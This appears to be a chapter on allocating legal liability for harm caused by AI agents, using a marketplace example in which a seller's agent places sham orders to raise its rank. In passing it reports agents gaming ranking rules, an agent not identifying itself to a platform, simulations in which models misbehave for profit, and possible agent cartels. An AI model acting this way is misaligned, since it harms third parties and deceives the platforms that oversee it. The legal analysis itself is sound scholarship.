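A platform may not know that it has admitted an agent. Smith's bots signed up as members of family plans, and Perplexity's agent did not identify itself to Amazon. *Building Responsible AI Agents* (Melcher, Culp and Harned) advises developers to make their agents identify themselves and to keep records of what users have agreed to. A developer that disguises its agent has a weak argument that the platform should have stopped it.

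It is fairer to hold a platform responsible for abuse that it continued to reward and could reasonably have detected. A streaming service that sees an account playing 636 songs a day can withhold payment while it investigates, whether or not it knowingly admitted a bot.

The AI AGENT Act would strengthen the case for this narrower responsibility. If the law required the marketplace to accept registered agents, it would be unfair to blame the marketplace merely for letting the seller's agent in. But the marketplace could still cut off an agent that abused its access, and it would still decide whether cancelled orders improve a shop's rank.

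## Should the party who could prevent the harm most cheaply pay?

The marketplace decides whether cancelled orders count, so it could end most of the couriers' wasted trips with one change to its formula. Many economists and some judges would consider that a good reason to make it pay. They would put the loss on the least-cost avoider. That party would then have a reason to act whenever prevention costs less than the harm, and nobody would have to decide who behaved badly.

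### From Coase to Calabresi

The idea goes back to the British economist Ronald Coase. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) argued that harms such as factory smoke are reciprocal. Stopping the smoke protects the neighbours but hurts the factory's owner, so the law has to choose which harm to allow. Most economists at the time thought the factory should pay for the damage, pay a tax or move away.

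In his main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm, and a third animal would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, that animal costs him $3. If he doesn't, keeping it means turning down the up to $3 the farmer would offer him to give it up. The animal costs him $3 either way, so he keeps the same number of cattle, and the law affects only which of the two men is richer.

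This works only if bargaining is free, and Coase thought it rarely was. People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. If that costs more than they would gain, they don't bargain, and the original legal rule stands. The couriers would gain $90,000 a year from a repair that costs the marketplace $15,000, so they could pay for it themselves, but they would have to organise and agree on shares, and each would prefer to let the others pay.

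Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, built a theory of accident law on similar reasoning in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He wanted the law to minimise the total cost of accidents, including what people spend on avoiding them. Pardolesi and Tassone write in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that this total also includes the cost of spreading losses and the cost of running the legal system.

Calabresi identified the least-cost avoider by imagining that the loss could fall on anyone and asking whom that person would most want to pay to behave differently. If the couriers bore the loss and could bargain freely, paying the marketplace $15,000 would save them $90,000, a net gain of $75,000. Paying the seller $30,000 would save them $80,000, a net gain of $50,000. They would pay the marketplace, so it is the least-cost avoider.

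*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) lists more than ten cases in which American courts have used the idea. One that is especially useful to the couriers is *Union Oil Co. v. Oppen* (1974), in which commercial fishermen sued over an oil spill off Santa Barbara. They had lost only money, but the Ninth Circuit let them claim, partly because the oil companies could avoid such losses far more cheaply than the fishermen could. The court warned that other local businesses might not be able to recover. The couriers could reply that, like the fishermen, they are a small group who cannot protect themselves.

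### The Hand formula

Courts also compare costs in ordinary negligence cases. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose and sank with nobody on board. Under his formula, a defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. If there is a 1% chance of losing $50,000, the expected loss is $500, so a defendant should take a $300 precaution that removes the risk but need not take a $700 one.

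The yearly losses in the marketplace example already account for probability. The repair costs $15,000 and saves $90,000, so a marketplace that fails to make it is careless. Restraining the agent costs the seller $30,000 and saves $80,000, so a seller who fails to do so is careless too. A court that applies the formula to each party separately will find both careless, and the formula gives it no reason to choose between them.

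*Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972), the Spanish translation of a *Yale Law Journal* article, shows that the formula can lead the party with the higher prevention cost to act. Suppose an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5, and the victim could prevent it for $50. Under the old rule that a careless victim recovers nothing, the injurer can do nothing, because the victim must spend the $50 or lose any claim. The accident is prevented, but for $45 more than necessary.

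Under another proposed test, the court asks which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. That party pays whether or not it was careless. For example, an employer may know that workers sometimes misuse a machine and be able to buy one that is harder to misuse. The employer is then the better party to hold liable, even if a worker was careless. A marketplace that knows sellers' agents chase a higher rank is in much the same position.

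Under the Hand formula, a judge has to decide whether the repair was worth $15,000, whereas under Calabresi and Hirschoff's approach the judge decides only whether the marketplace was the right party to make that calculation. The choice also determines whether the couriers are compensated for the $10,000 a year they still lose after the repair. A marketplace that has taken reasonable care owes them nothing in negligence, but one that is liable as the least-cost avoider pays for that loss.

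### Solving the marketplace example

Adding the couriers' loss to the cost of prevention gives the total cost of each outcome, in thousands of dollars a year.

| Who acts | Couriers' loss | Cost of prevention | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Only the marketplace repairs its formula | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Only the seller restrains its agent | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Both | 0 | 45 | 45 |

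It is cheapest for the marketplace alone to act. Once it has repaired the formula, restraining the agent would cost another $30,000 and prevent only the remaining $10,000 in losses. The marketplace should therefore pay. If it is liable for the couriers' whole loss, it will repair the formula, because the $15,000 repair and $10,000 in compensation total $25,000, while leaving the formula alone would mean paying the couriers $100,000.

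If the law made the seller pay instead, the seller would restrain its agent and compensate the couriers for the remaining $20,000, at a total cost of $50,000. It could do better by paying the marketplace up to $40,000 to repair the formula. Such a bargain is plausible with a single seller, but if there were hundreds, each would wait for another to pay.

The couriers may not know which company is the least-cost avoider. Calabresi and Hirschoff would normally let an outsider sue either company, and the company that paid could then recover the money from the least-cost avoider. They would reject a claim against the wrong company only if the right one was obvious and a second lawsuit would cost too much.

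The seller with the badly behaved agent becomes the cheaper avoider once the repair costs more than $40,000, because the repair and the couriers' remaining loss then total more than $50,000. This could easily happen if the formula also does some good. Counting orders immediately may help new, honest shops get noticed, and waiting until delivery would slow them down. If that delay cost honest sellers $30,000 a year, the true cost of the repair would be $45,000, which is above the threshold. A court could easily miss this, because the marketplace itself would still pay only $15,000. For the same reason, a liable marketplace would make the repair at the honest sellers' expense.

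### Designer, operator or developer?

A rule designer is often the cheapest avoider because one repair stops every agent that might exploit the flaw. If ten sellers had agents like the one in the example, restraining them all would cost $300,000, while the repair would still cost $15,000. The designer also sees what everyone does, so a marketplace can compare cancellations across all its shops, as a music streaming service can compare its accounts. Sometimes only the designer can make the repair. No customer of the Australian gym could have added the missing authorisation check to its booking system.

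But an operator knows what it told its agent to do and can change the instruction. Andrew could have told his assistant, in one sentence, to leave other customers' bookings alone. No designer can anticipate every abuse, as CAISO learned when JPMorgan's traders kept finding new ways to profit from its payment rules. An operator may also use the same agent in many places. If a seller traded on ten marketplaces with the same flaw, restraining its agent once for $30,000 would be cheaper than repairing all ten marketplaces at $15,000 each.

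When the designer loses only its own money, the law can let the designer choose its precautions. This is the economic logic of paragraph 75 of the Oslo judgment.

The developer can prevent the harm most cheaply when the same misconduct appears in many settings and training can remove it. Suppose training an agent never to place sham orders costs $200,000 and works as well as repairing the marketplace. Training would cost more than repairing one marketplace but less than repairing 14, which would cost $210,000. The vending machine simulations suggest that some models are less likely than others to misbehave when misconduct is profitable, but not that a developer can reliably train the misconduct out.

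A developer may also be the only party that can learn how to reduce a risk. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagine a medicine that causes one patient in a million to lose a leg. Warning patients achieves little if they need the medicine and cannot tell who is at risk. The manufacturer can look for a test or a safer drug, so it should pay even if neither exists yet. A shopkeeper who reads that an agent "may behave unexpectedly" is just as unable to prevent harm as the patient, unless the warning explains what to watch for and the product lets the shopkeeper stop the agent.

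### Herbosch and Kolt on AI agents

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) applies this kind of economic reasoning to agents. Developers would be strictly liable for the harm their agents cause, except for risks an operator knowingly took and for agents that bring large benefits to people who don't pay for them. Operators would be liable only for negligence, but their duty would grow with their knowledge. A doctor using a simple, well-documented tool would be close to strictly liable, while the owner of a self-driving car would not. The Hand formula would still limit an operator's duty, because it doesn't require precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent.

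Herbosch doubts that private bargaining can correct a bad rule, because a developer that cannot predict its agent's behaviour cannot tell customers what risk they are taking on. Leaving losses on outsiders is also pointless if they do not know an agent is involved, as is the case for the couriers and for a cyclist hit by a self-driving car.

Herbosch's analysis covers developers, operators and victims, and would need to be extended to cover rule designers. Otherwise, the seller and the agent's developer would pay the couriers, and the marketplace would have no reason to repair its formula. If the seller then restrained its agent, the total cost would be $50,000, twice the necessary amount. The couriers would also need a change in the law because, as Herbosch acknowledges, American product liability does not cover purely economic losses.

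Kolt would allocate liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. A court would consider who had access to information such as safety tests, who could change the agent, and who had the money and technical skill to act. Kolt rejects blame as the main criterion because everyone involved could point to the agent's autonomy, and operators could even reduce their liability by supervising their agents less.

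Like Herbosch, Kolt discusses the parties who build, supply and use agents. The first criterion extends easily to a rule designer, who cannot change the agent but can change the incentives it responds to. The second criterion fits less well with the least-cost approach, because a rich company is not necessarily the one that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Resources matter if an operator is insolvent, but a court that gave them too much weight would always make the largest company pay.

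Kolt also questions whether liability for such unpredictable agents should be limited to foreseeable harm. That question matters less under Calabresi and Hirschoff's approach, because a marketplace can be the party best placed to search for flaws even if nobody could have predicted the one an agent found.

### Do courts know enough to choose?

Courts rarely have figures for what it would have cost each party to prevent the harm. Calabresi and Hirschoff note that Hand thought the elements of his own formula were practically impossible to quantify. According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, the economist Mario Rizzo went further and argued that courts cannot tell which party could prevent the harm more cheaply when technology keeps changing. He preferred to make whoever caused the harm pay, however reasonably they had behaved. His rule is simpler when one party caused the harm, but it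 does not settle whether a marketplace or a seller should pay when both contributed.

A court can often rank the parties by how cheaply they could have prevented the harm without knowing the exact figures. In the example, the marketplace would still be the right party to hold liable even if the repair cost more than twice the estimated $15,000. Designers also sometimes calculate the costs themselves. CAISO estimated that one of its repairs would have cost honest power plants less in all of 2010 than some individual plants were making in a day from the strategy the repair targeted. A court with those figures could easily have decided whether the repair was worthwhile.

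Courts can rely on general rules about who is liable instead of investigating every case from the beginning. Calabresi and Hirschoff observe that American law holds companies that use explosives liable almost without exception, but lets a manufacturer argue that a particular user was better placed to avoid the harm. A legislature could similarly presume that marketplaces are best placed to prevent abuse of their rankings, and let them prove otherwise. This would save legal costs but produce some wrong decisions.

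Hindsight is a harder problem because a flaw looks cheap to fix once an agent has exploited it and everyone knows what to change. Suppose the formula had 20 possible weak points, each costing $15,000 to close, and nobody knew which one agents would exploit. Closing them all would have cost $300,000, three times the couriers' loss. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa point out that courts may rely on cost information the parties did not have when they needed to act, which distorts the parties' incentives.

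A fair comparison therefore includes the cost of finding the flaw. If the marketplace could have found it with $10,000 of tests, prevention would have cost $25,000 in all, and the marketplace would still be the cheaper avoider. If finding it would have cost $30,000, the seller would be the cheaper avoider. After the first few complaints, though, finding the flaw costs almost nothing.

### Waiting for someone else to act

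Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's main objection is that the parties may not know which of them is the least-cost avoider. In their example, someone is drowning in a river with a bystander on each bank. Either bystander could attempt a rescue, but neither knows how hard it would be for the other.

Suppose two companies could each prevent a $100,000 loss for $60,000, and each thinks a court is equally likely to hold either of them liable as the cheaper avoider. Preventing the loss costs a company $60,000 for certain, while doing nothing costs it $50,000 on average, even if the other company also does nothing. Both therefore do nothing, and the loss occurs.

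Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this a "tragedy of common safety", because each party pays for its own precautions but both benefit from them. They suggest having a regulator fine anyone who omits a required precaution, whether or not harm follows. Another solution is to let the party that takes precautions recover part of the cost from the other. They admit that they assume an ideal regulator, which online marketplaces do not have.

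A marketplace and an AI developer that have never dealt with each other may each reasonably expect the other to stop the agent. This problem is less serious between a marketplace and its sellers, because the marketplace can assign responsibilities in its terms.

### The cheapest party can change

AI agents may also change the costs faster than courts can follow. If agents find new weak points after each repair, a marketplace might have to fix its formula three times a year. At $15,000 each, the repairs would cost $45,000, and the seller would become the cheaper avoider because it could restrain its agent for $30,000. If better tools cut the seller's cost to $5,000 and the marketplace needed only one repair, the best outcome would be for both parties to act, at a total cost of $20,000.

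Courts could reconsider the question in every case, but companies would then struggle to plan or buy insurance. Calabresi and Hirschoff's approach is more stable because it places liability on the party that can keep track of the risk and look for better precautions. Liability also gives that party a reason to involve others in preventing harm. A marketplace that still owed the couriers $10,000 after its repair would benefit from requiring sellers to restrain their agents, even if it had to reimburse the $5,000 cost.

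### Would everyone else become careless?

If the marketplace always pays, the seller has less reason to supervise its agent and might switch to a more aggressive one. If that raised the couriers' loss after the repair from $10,000 to $40,000, the total cost would be $55,000, more than if the law had made the seller pay.

The marketplace can limit abuse by charging the sellers responsible or excluding them, but only if it can detect the abuse and the sellers can pay. Courts can also refuse to let a careless party shift its loss to another. Herbosch, for instance, would not let an operator pass a loss on to the developer if the operator's own carelessness caused it. When several parties need a reason to take care, dividing the loss between them, for instance by Shapley shares, may work better than making one party pay all of it.

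### What about profit and wrongdoing?

Many people would find it unfair to charge the marketplace while the seller keeps its higher rank. A $20 lock might have prevented a $1,000 burglary, but few people would think the householder should bear the loss while the burglar keeps the money. Coase's view of harm as reciprocal does not seem to account for the difference between the householder and the burglar.

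The least-cost approach can account for much of this difference, because not stealing costs society nothing. The burglar gives up a gain, but that gain was only the householder's loss. JPMorgan could likewise have avoided the harm in California by not submitting the misleading bids. The seller in the example is different because it did not know what its agent was doing, and supervising the agent would have cost money. If it had seen the cancelled orders and let the agent continue, it would have been the least-cost avoider, because it could have prevented further harm simply by telling the agent to stop.

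The difficult case is a seller that is unaware of its agent's sham orders, because it profits from them and pays nothing. Calabresi and Hirschoff accept that courts should also consider fairness and who ends up poorer, which a comparison of prevention costs leaves out. The marketplace could pay the couriers and still take away the rank that the seller gained through the sham orders. Taking away the rank would not require proof that the seller was careless.

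## How can the loss be divided when the rule and the agent both caused it?

A court can hold both the marketplace and the seller liable and divide the loss between them, instead of making the marketplace pay for everything. It must first find that each company caused the loss, and then it needs a way to set their shares.

### Two causes of one loss

Both companies meet the "but for" test, because repairing the formula would have cut the couriers' $100,000 loss to $10,000, and restraining the agent would have cut it to $20,000. The two savings total $170,000, more than the loss itself, because most of the loss would not have happened without both failures and is therefore counted once against each company.

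The couriers can still recover only the $100,000 they lost, but neither company can avoid liability by blaming the other. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a defendant's conduct need only be one of the causes, whether the other causes were innocent or wrongful.

Courts normally compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had been careful, not if it had stayed out of business. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, illustrate this with a cricket ground that should have a ten-foot wall but has a nine-foot one. If a ball flies over at eleven feet, the owner's carelessness did not cause the damage, because a ten-foot wall would not have stopped it either. By the same logic, the marketplace's carelessness caused the $90,000 of loss that a repair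 would have prevented, but not the $10,000 that would have remained.

In a dispute, nobody may know how sellers' agents would have behaved under a repaired formula. Lando and Schweizer explain that under the Restatement, once a victim proves that a defendant's carelessness caused some of the damage, the defendant must supply the evidence for dividing it. If no such evidence exists, the court treats the defendant as having caused all the damage. A marketplace therefore has good reason to keep records of cancellations.

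### When either cause would have been enough

The "but for" test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the loss. Suppose two sellers share a building, and each one's agent places a sham order at the same moment. One courier sets out to collect both. If only one order had been placed, the courier would still have made the same wasted trip. Neither order passes the test, so both sellers would escape liability for a trip that at least one of them caused.

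The law professor Richard Wright proposed a solution in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Under his test, a cause is a "necessary element of a sufficient set", or NESS. A court looks for a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm, and asks whether the set would still have been enough without the defendant's conduct. One sham order, an available courier and software that dispatches couriers immediately are enough to produce a wasted trip. Without the order, the other two conditions are not enough, so the order is a cause. By the same reasoning, the second order is also a cause.

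Wright built on Hart and Honoré, who had developed a test nearly identical to his, according to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*. In *Causation*, Wright and Puppe (2024) trace the idea to the philosopher John Stuart Mill and argue that courts should use the test generally, not only when "but for" gives an absurd answer.

American law makes an exception when each cause would have been enough on its own to cause the loss. The classic example is a Minnesota case from 1920, in which a railway's fire merged with another fire before reaching the claimant's property. The Restatement adopted the same approach in a section that the Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) quotes. That section refers only to physical harm, so couriers who lost money would have to persuade a court to extend it.

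A harder case is when three people push a car over a cliff and any two could have done it. No single push was necessary or sufficient. The NESS test still makes each person a cause, because each push was a necessary part of a pair that was sufficient. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, objects that this reasoning lets courts find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. The worry is reasonable when hundreds of agents exploit the same flaw, since a seller whose agent placed one sham order could count as a cause of a very large loss. Charging that seller a small share of the damages would be fair, provided the seller doesn't also have to cover everyone else's share.

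Counting overlapping causes can give each party a stronger financial incentive to prevent harm. In one of Lando and Schweizer's examples, two firms pollute a river and together kill fish worth 100, but either firm alone would have killed fish worth 70. Each could prevent its pollution for 49, so stopping both is worthwhile at a total cost of 98. Under the "but for" test, each firm owes only the 30 that its own pollution added. If each expects the other to pollute, both will pay 30 rather than spend 49 on prevention. If they must share the full loss equally, each owes 50, which makes prevention cheaper than polluting.

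The marketplace example does not have this problem because the flawed formula and the unrestrained agent do far more damage together than separately. The amounts that each company is a "but for" cause of therefore add up to more than the loss, and the difficulty is choosing how to divide the loss between them.

### Who pays the couriers, and who pays whom

Many courts divide a loss by comparative fault. The judge or jury gives each party a percentage based on how careless it was and how much its conduct contributed to the harm. Gabison and Xian point out that American law can hold people liable for carelessly choosing or supervising those who act for them, so a seller's percentage might depend on how it chose and monitored its agent. A victim who was partly at fault usually receives less, and in a few American states receives nothing, but the couriers were not at fault.

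The amount a victim can collect from each defendant depends on the type of liability as well as the percentages. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any one of them. A defendant that pays more than its share can then bring a contribution claim against the others to recover the excess.

The English case *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001) shows how this works (Ferey and Dehez, 2016, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*). Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak after childhood polio, tripped on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. Hospital doctors later carelessly advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her entire claim for £165,953 and sought a contribution from the hospital trust. The Court of Appeal attributed £53,945 to the fall alone and £112,008 to the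 amputation. It held the bank responsible for all of the first amount, and for 25% of the second because the fall had brought her to the doctors. The bank therefore bore £81,947 and the trust £84,006.

The Restatement recommends a similar method, in which a court first separates the parts of the loss that it can trace to particular defendants, then assigns percentages for each part that it cannot separate further. In the marketplace example, $20,000 of the loss comes from the unrepaired rule alone and $10,000 from the unrestrained agent alone. The remaining $70,000 occurs only because both companies failed to act.

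### Shapley shares

The Shapley value, which Zhang and Xu used to divide the gains from an agent, can also divide a loss. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) applies it to damage that several people caused together. Each party's share is the harm its failure adds, averaged over every possible order of the failures.

With two companies, there are only two orders. If the marketplace's failure comes first, it adds $20,000 to the loss, and the seller's failure adds the other $80,000. If the seller's failure comes first, it adds $10,000, and the marketplace's adds $90,000.

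- Marketplace: (20 + 90) ÷ 2 = 55
- Seller: (10 + 80) ÷ 2 = 45

The marketplace therefore pays $55,000 and the seller $45,000. A court would get the same result by charging each company for the harm caused by its failure alone and splitting the remaining $70,000 equally.

Ferey and Dehez defend the formula as the only one with three properties. The payments add up to the victim's loss. Two defendants whose conduct adds the same harm in every combination pay the same. Increasing the harm that a defendant's conduct adds never reduces what that defendant pays. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* similarly defends using the formula to divide compensation among companies that fixed prices, which could matter if agents like those in the vending machine simulations formed a real cartel.

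Equal treatment is only a starting point, because one defendant may have behaved much worse than another. Dehez and Ferey allow a court to give the defendants different weights, but each should pay at least the damage it would have caused alone, and no more than the damage it added to what the others would have caused without it. The marketplace's share could therefore be from $20,000 to $90,000. If the court thought the marketplace deserved three-quarters of the blame for the $70,000, the marketplace would pay that portion plus its $20,000, or $72,500 in total. The division in *Webb* follows the same pattern, with weights of 25% and 75%.

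The result also depends on what "alone" means. The $20,000 is the loss that would remain if the seller restrained its agent but the marketplace didn't repair its formula. If the court instead imagined that there was no agent, the formula would cause no loss. Likewise, if there were no reward for cancelled orders, the agent would have no reason to place them. Each company alone would then cause no loss, and together they would cause $100,000, so their shares would be equal. Comparing with careful conduct is better, because the couriers are complaining about the companies' carelessness, not about the existence of marketplaces and agents.

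### How fixed percentages can misfire

A fair division of past harm can give companies poor incentives for the future. Suppose a law or contract assigns 55% of the loss to the marketplace and 45% to the seller, whatever precautions either takes. Each company pays for its own precautions and its share of the couriers' losses. The amounts are again in thousands of dollars a year.

| Who acts | Couriers' loss | Cost to the marketplace | Cost to the seller | Total cost |
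|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Only the marketplace repairs its formula | 10 | 20.5 | 4.5 | 25 |
| Only the seller restrains its agent | 20 | 11 | 39 | 50 |
| Both | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 |

If the marketplace expects the seller to do nothing, it will repair the formula, because that leaves it with costs of $20,500 instead of $55,000. The seller will then do nothing, because its $4,500 share of the remaining loss is less than the $30,000 it would spend on restraint. Neither company would gain by changing its choice, and the total cost is $25,000, the lowest possible.

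But another outcome is just as stable. If the seller expects the marketplace to do nothing, it will restrain its agent, because it pays $39,000 if it does and $45,000 if it doesn't. The marketplace then pays $11,000 if it leaves the formula alone and $15,000 if it repairs the formula, so it does nothing. The total cost is $50,000, twice as much as necessary.

The marketplace prefers this second outcome, which costs it $11,000 instead of $20,500, so it has a reason to announce that it won't change its ranking and then wait for the seller to give in. A seller that believes the announcement will restrain its agent, even though a repair would cost everyone much less in total.

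A larger share for the marketplace would solve the problem. When the marketplace does nothing, restraining the agent saves $80,000 of the couriers' loss. A seller that bears less than 37.5% of the loss would save less than the $30,000 that restraint costs, so it won't act, and the marketplace then has to repair the formula. A 70/30 split would therefore work, and it falls within Dehez and Ferey's limits. Ferey and Dehez suggest that courts could choose, among the acceptable divisions, the one that gives the best incentives. Here, the marketplace, as the least-cost avoider, would pay a larger share of the loss but not all of it.

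Guttel and Leshem (2014), in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability*, find a more general problem with dividing strict liability in proportion to responsibility. When one party's precaution can substitute for another's, each has too little reason to take precautions. Repairing the rule and restraining the agent are such substitutes, because either one prevents most of the harm.

### Why sharing weakens incentives

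In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström explained why people who share what they produce may work too little. Suppose two people split their earnings equally. An extra hour of work by either one brings in $30, and that person would need $20 to make the effort worthwhile. The hour benefits the team, but the person who works it receives only $15, so neither works it. Holmström showed that when only a team's total output can be observed, no way of dividing it into shares that add up to exactly that output will make every member work as hard as the team would want. This is because a drop in output could be anyone's fault. To deter every member from slacking, all of them would have to lose pay at once, and their combined loss would be larger than the drop in output. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the full proof.

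The marketplace faces the same problem in the $50,000 outcome. A repair would cost $15,000 and save the couriers another $20,000. But 45% of that saving would go to the seller, leaving the marketplace only $11,000.

The comparison is limited because Holmström's result concerns teams that need effort from everyone, whereas here it is best for only the marketplace to act. The 55/45 split allows that outcome, but it also allows a worse one.

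Holmström's remedy was to stop requiring the payments to equal the total being divided. A team could, for example, pay its members nothing unless its total output reached a target. Similarly, the marketplace and the seller could each be charged the couriers' full loss. The marketplace would then repair its formula whatever the seller did, because spending $15,000 would save it either $90,000 or $20,000. The seller would do nothing, since it would rather pay the remaining $10,000 than spend $30,000. The couriers would receive $10,000, and the other $10,000 could go to a public fund. Ferey and Dehez point out that people may find this unfair, since the defendants together pay for more harm than they caused.

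A negligence standard can produce the same behaviour without charging anyone twice. In the bad outcome, the seller restrains its agent and the marketplace does nothing. Under negligence, the seller owes nothing because it was careful, and the marketplace, as the only careless party, must pay for the couriers' entire $20,000 loss. The marketplace would rather spend $15,000 on the repair. Once it has repaired its formula, a reasonable seller doesn't need to spend $30,000 to prevent a $10,000 loss, so a court would not call the seller careless for leaving its agent alone. This combination is the cheapest outcome and now the only stable one.

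Lando and Schweizer prove more generally that every stable outcome is efficient if careful parties owe nothing and the careless ones together must always cover the extra loss that carelessness caused. The division between careless parties matters much less, because each can avoid its whole share by being careful. Shapley shares also work well under this rule, so the earlier example failed because it applied 55% and 45% regardless of what each company had done. The proof assumes that courts know what reasonable care requires of each company.

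### When the seller cannot pay

Suppose neither company took precautions and the seller has only $25,000. Under several liability, the marketplace pays its $55,000 share, the seller pays its $25,000, and the couriers receive $80,000. Under joint and several liability, the couriers can collect the full $100,000 from the marketplace, which can then recover only $25,000 from the seller, leaving it with a $75,000 loss.

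The difference is whether the couriers or the marketplace should bear the loss the seller can't pay. The marketplace can fairly complain that it is paying $20,000 for someone else's carelessness. But the couriers were not careless at all and could not choose a richer seller, while the marketplace could have asked its sellers for a deposit or proof of insurance before letting their agents place orders. This would also help keep sellers careful, since a seller that can lose at most $25,000 has little reason to spend $30,000 on restraint.

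Joint and several liability can make a developer that a jury found only 1% at fault pay nearly the whole loss if no other defendant has money. Many American states therefore apply it only to defendants whose share of the fault reaches a threshold, often 50% or 51%. The marketplace's 55% would meet either threshold. If the jury gave it 45% instead, it would owe only $45,000, and with the seller's $25,000 the couriers would receive $70,000, which is $30,000 less than at 55%.

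### Jurors who blame the machine

Some jurors may want to give part of the fault to the AI agent, which cannot pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where that fault goes when jurors learn that they cannot assign it to a machine. They recruited 199 people in the United States through the research platform Prolific and gave each of them two of four invented cases. The cases involved an AI system that deleted a business's data, a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan and a leaked manuscript.

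Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company providing the AI system, the person using it and the system itself. After being told that an AI system is not a legal person, they divided the fault again among the other three. In a final round, they learned some of the liability rules and watched a calculator convert their percentages into dollars.

About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. Participants blamed it more often when its provider had contributed to the harm. They did so in 37% of answers about the deleted data and 40% about the manuscript, compared with 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan. One participant thought the system deserved most of the blame for deleting important data without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame its provider separately.

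When participants had to reassign the AI's fault, they often gave some of it to the victim or the user. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage", and its size depends on the standard of comparison. Under a standard that assigns all of the AI's fault to the provider, leakage occurred in 71 of 97 answers (73%), and the victim's share rose in 40 of them. A more lenient standard spreads the AI's fault among the other parties in proportion to the fault they already had, much as courts often treat a bankrupt defendant's share. By that measure, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 answers (27%), and the victim took on extra fault in 13.

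One participant initially assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the provider, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, the participant raised the victim's share to 25% and lowered the provider's to 30%. If the loss were $100,000 and damages fell in proportion to the victim's fault, the victim could claim $75,000, compared with $90,000 if the provider had taken the AI's whole share. The study measured percentages of fault, not victims' average losses.

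A jury would have no obvious reason to blame the couriers, but it might shift fault from the marketplace to the seller because the seller used the agent. Under several liability, each percentage point of fault shifted to the penniless seller would cost the couriers $1,000.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for people and companies that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and unintentionally contribute to the same indivisible harm. A victim could then collect from the AI company even if jurors had moved much of the fault to a user with no money. Nevada and Oregon keep joint and several liability for some kinds of pollution, although they generally divide liability for negligence by share of fault. The proposal would not help when the AI's fault moves only to the victim, which happened in 23 of the 97 answers.

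Jurors who knew about the rule might invent fault to make a rich company pay. The final round offers some reassurance, since telling participants about a rule with an all-or-nothing threshold made an outcome favourable to the victim about four percentage points more likely, and only 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold. Some of those 10 were suspicious, however. One participant raised the provider's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the figure that triggered full liability, after assuming that the provider had made a promise to keep the data safe that the case description didn't mention.

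The experiment is evidence that people blame machines, but weaker evidence that real verdicts would follow the same pattern. Participants read short descriptions alone and online, while real jurors hear evidence from both sides and have to persuade each other.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal might also make small and medium-sized developers and deployers pay for other parties' faults, which could slow innovation. They think stronger incentives to prevent harm and buy insurance would justify this, but their experiment did not measure either effect. A small developer with a 5% share and a modest insurance policy could go bankrupt over a customer's mistake, while a large competitor could pay the same claim and survive. A fault threshold would protect the small developer but leave some victims without full compensation.

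The proposal has a more basic gap for the couriers, because it covers only those who deploy or use generative AI, and a marketplace that ranks shops with an ordinary formula does neither. If the seller and the agent's developer had both been careless, they could be jointly liable, but the marketplace would still owe only its own share.

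## When should someone pay without being at fault?

The marketplace and the seller can both behave reasonably, and the couriers can still lose money. Once the marketplace has repaired its formula, nobody is careless, so the couriers cannot recover their remaining loss of $10,000 a year by suing for negligence. Under strict liability, one of the companies would owe them that money even though neither was at fault. Economists who favour strict liability also value its effect on how often people take a risk.

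### Care and activity

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell argued that the number of accidents depends on both how carefully people act and how much they do. Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians, so more driving means more accidents. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care owes nothing, so he considers only his own enjoyment when deciding how far to drive. Under strict liability, he pays for the harm he causes, so he drives only when the trip is worth more to him than the expected harm to pedestrians.

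Liability rules affect how much customers buy from a business by changing its prices. Careful taxi drivers owe nothing under negligence, so their fares leave out the cost of the accidents they still cause, and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover that cost and people take fewer rides.

How much AI agents do matters because running one more task costs so little. Suppose a careful seller's agent can run four sales campaigns, which would earn the seller $5,000, $3,000, $1,500 and $600, and each would cost other people $1,000. Under negligence, the seller runs all four because it took care and doesn't have to pay for the harm. Under strict liability, it has to pay, so it skips the fourth, which would earn less than the harm it does. A court could in theory call the fourth campaign careless, but judges usually examine how a defendant did something, not how often.

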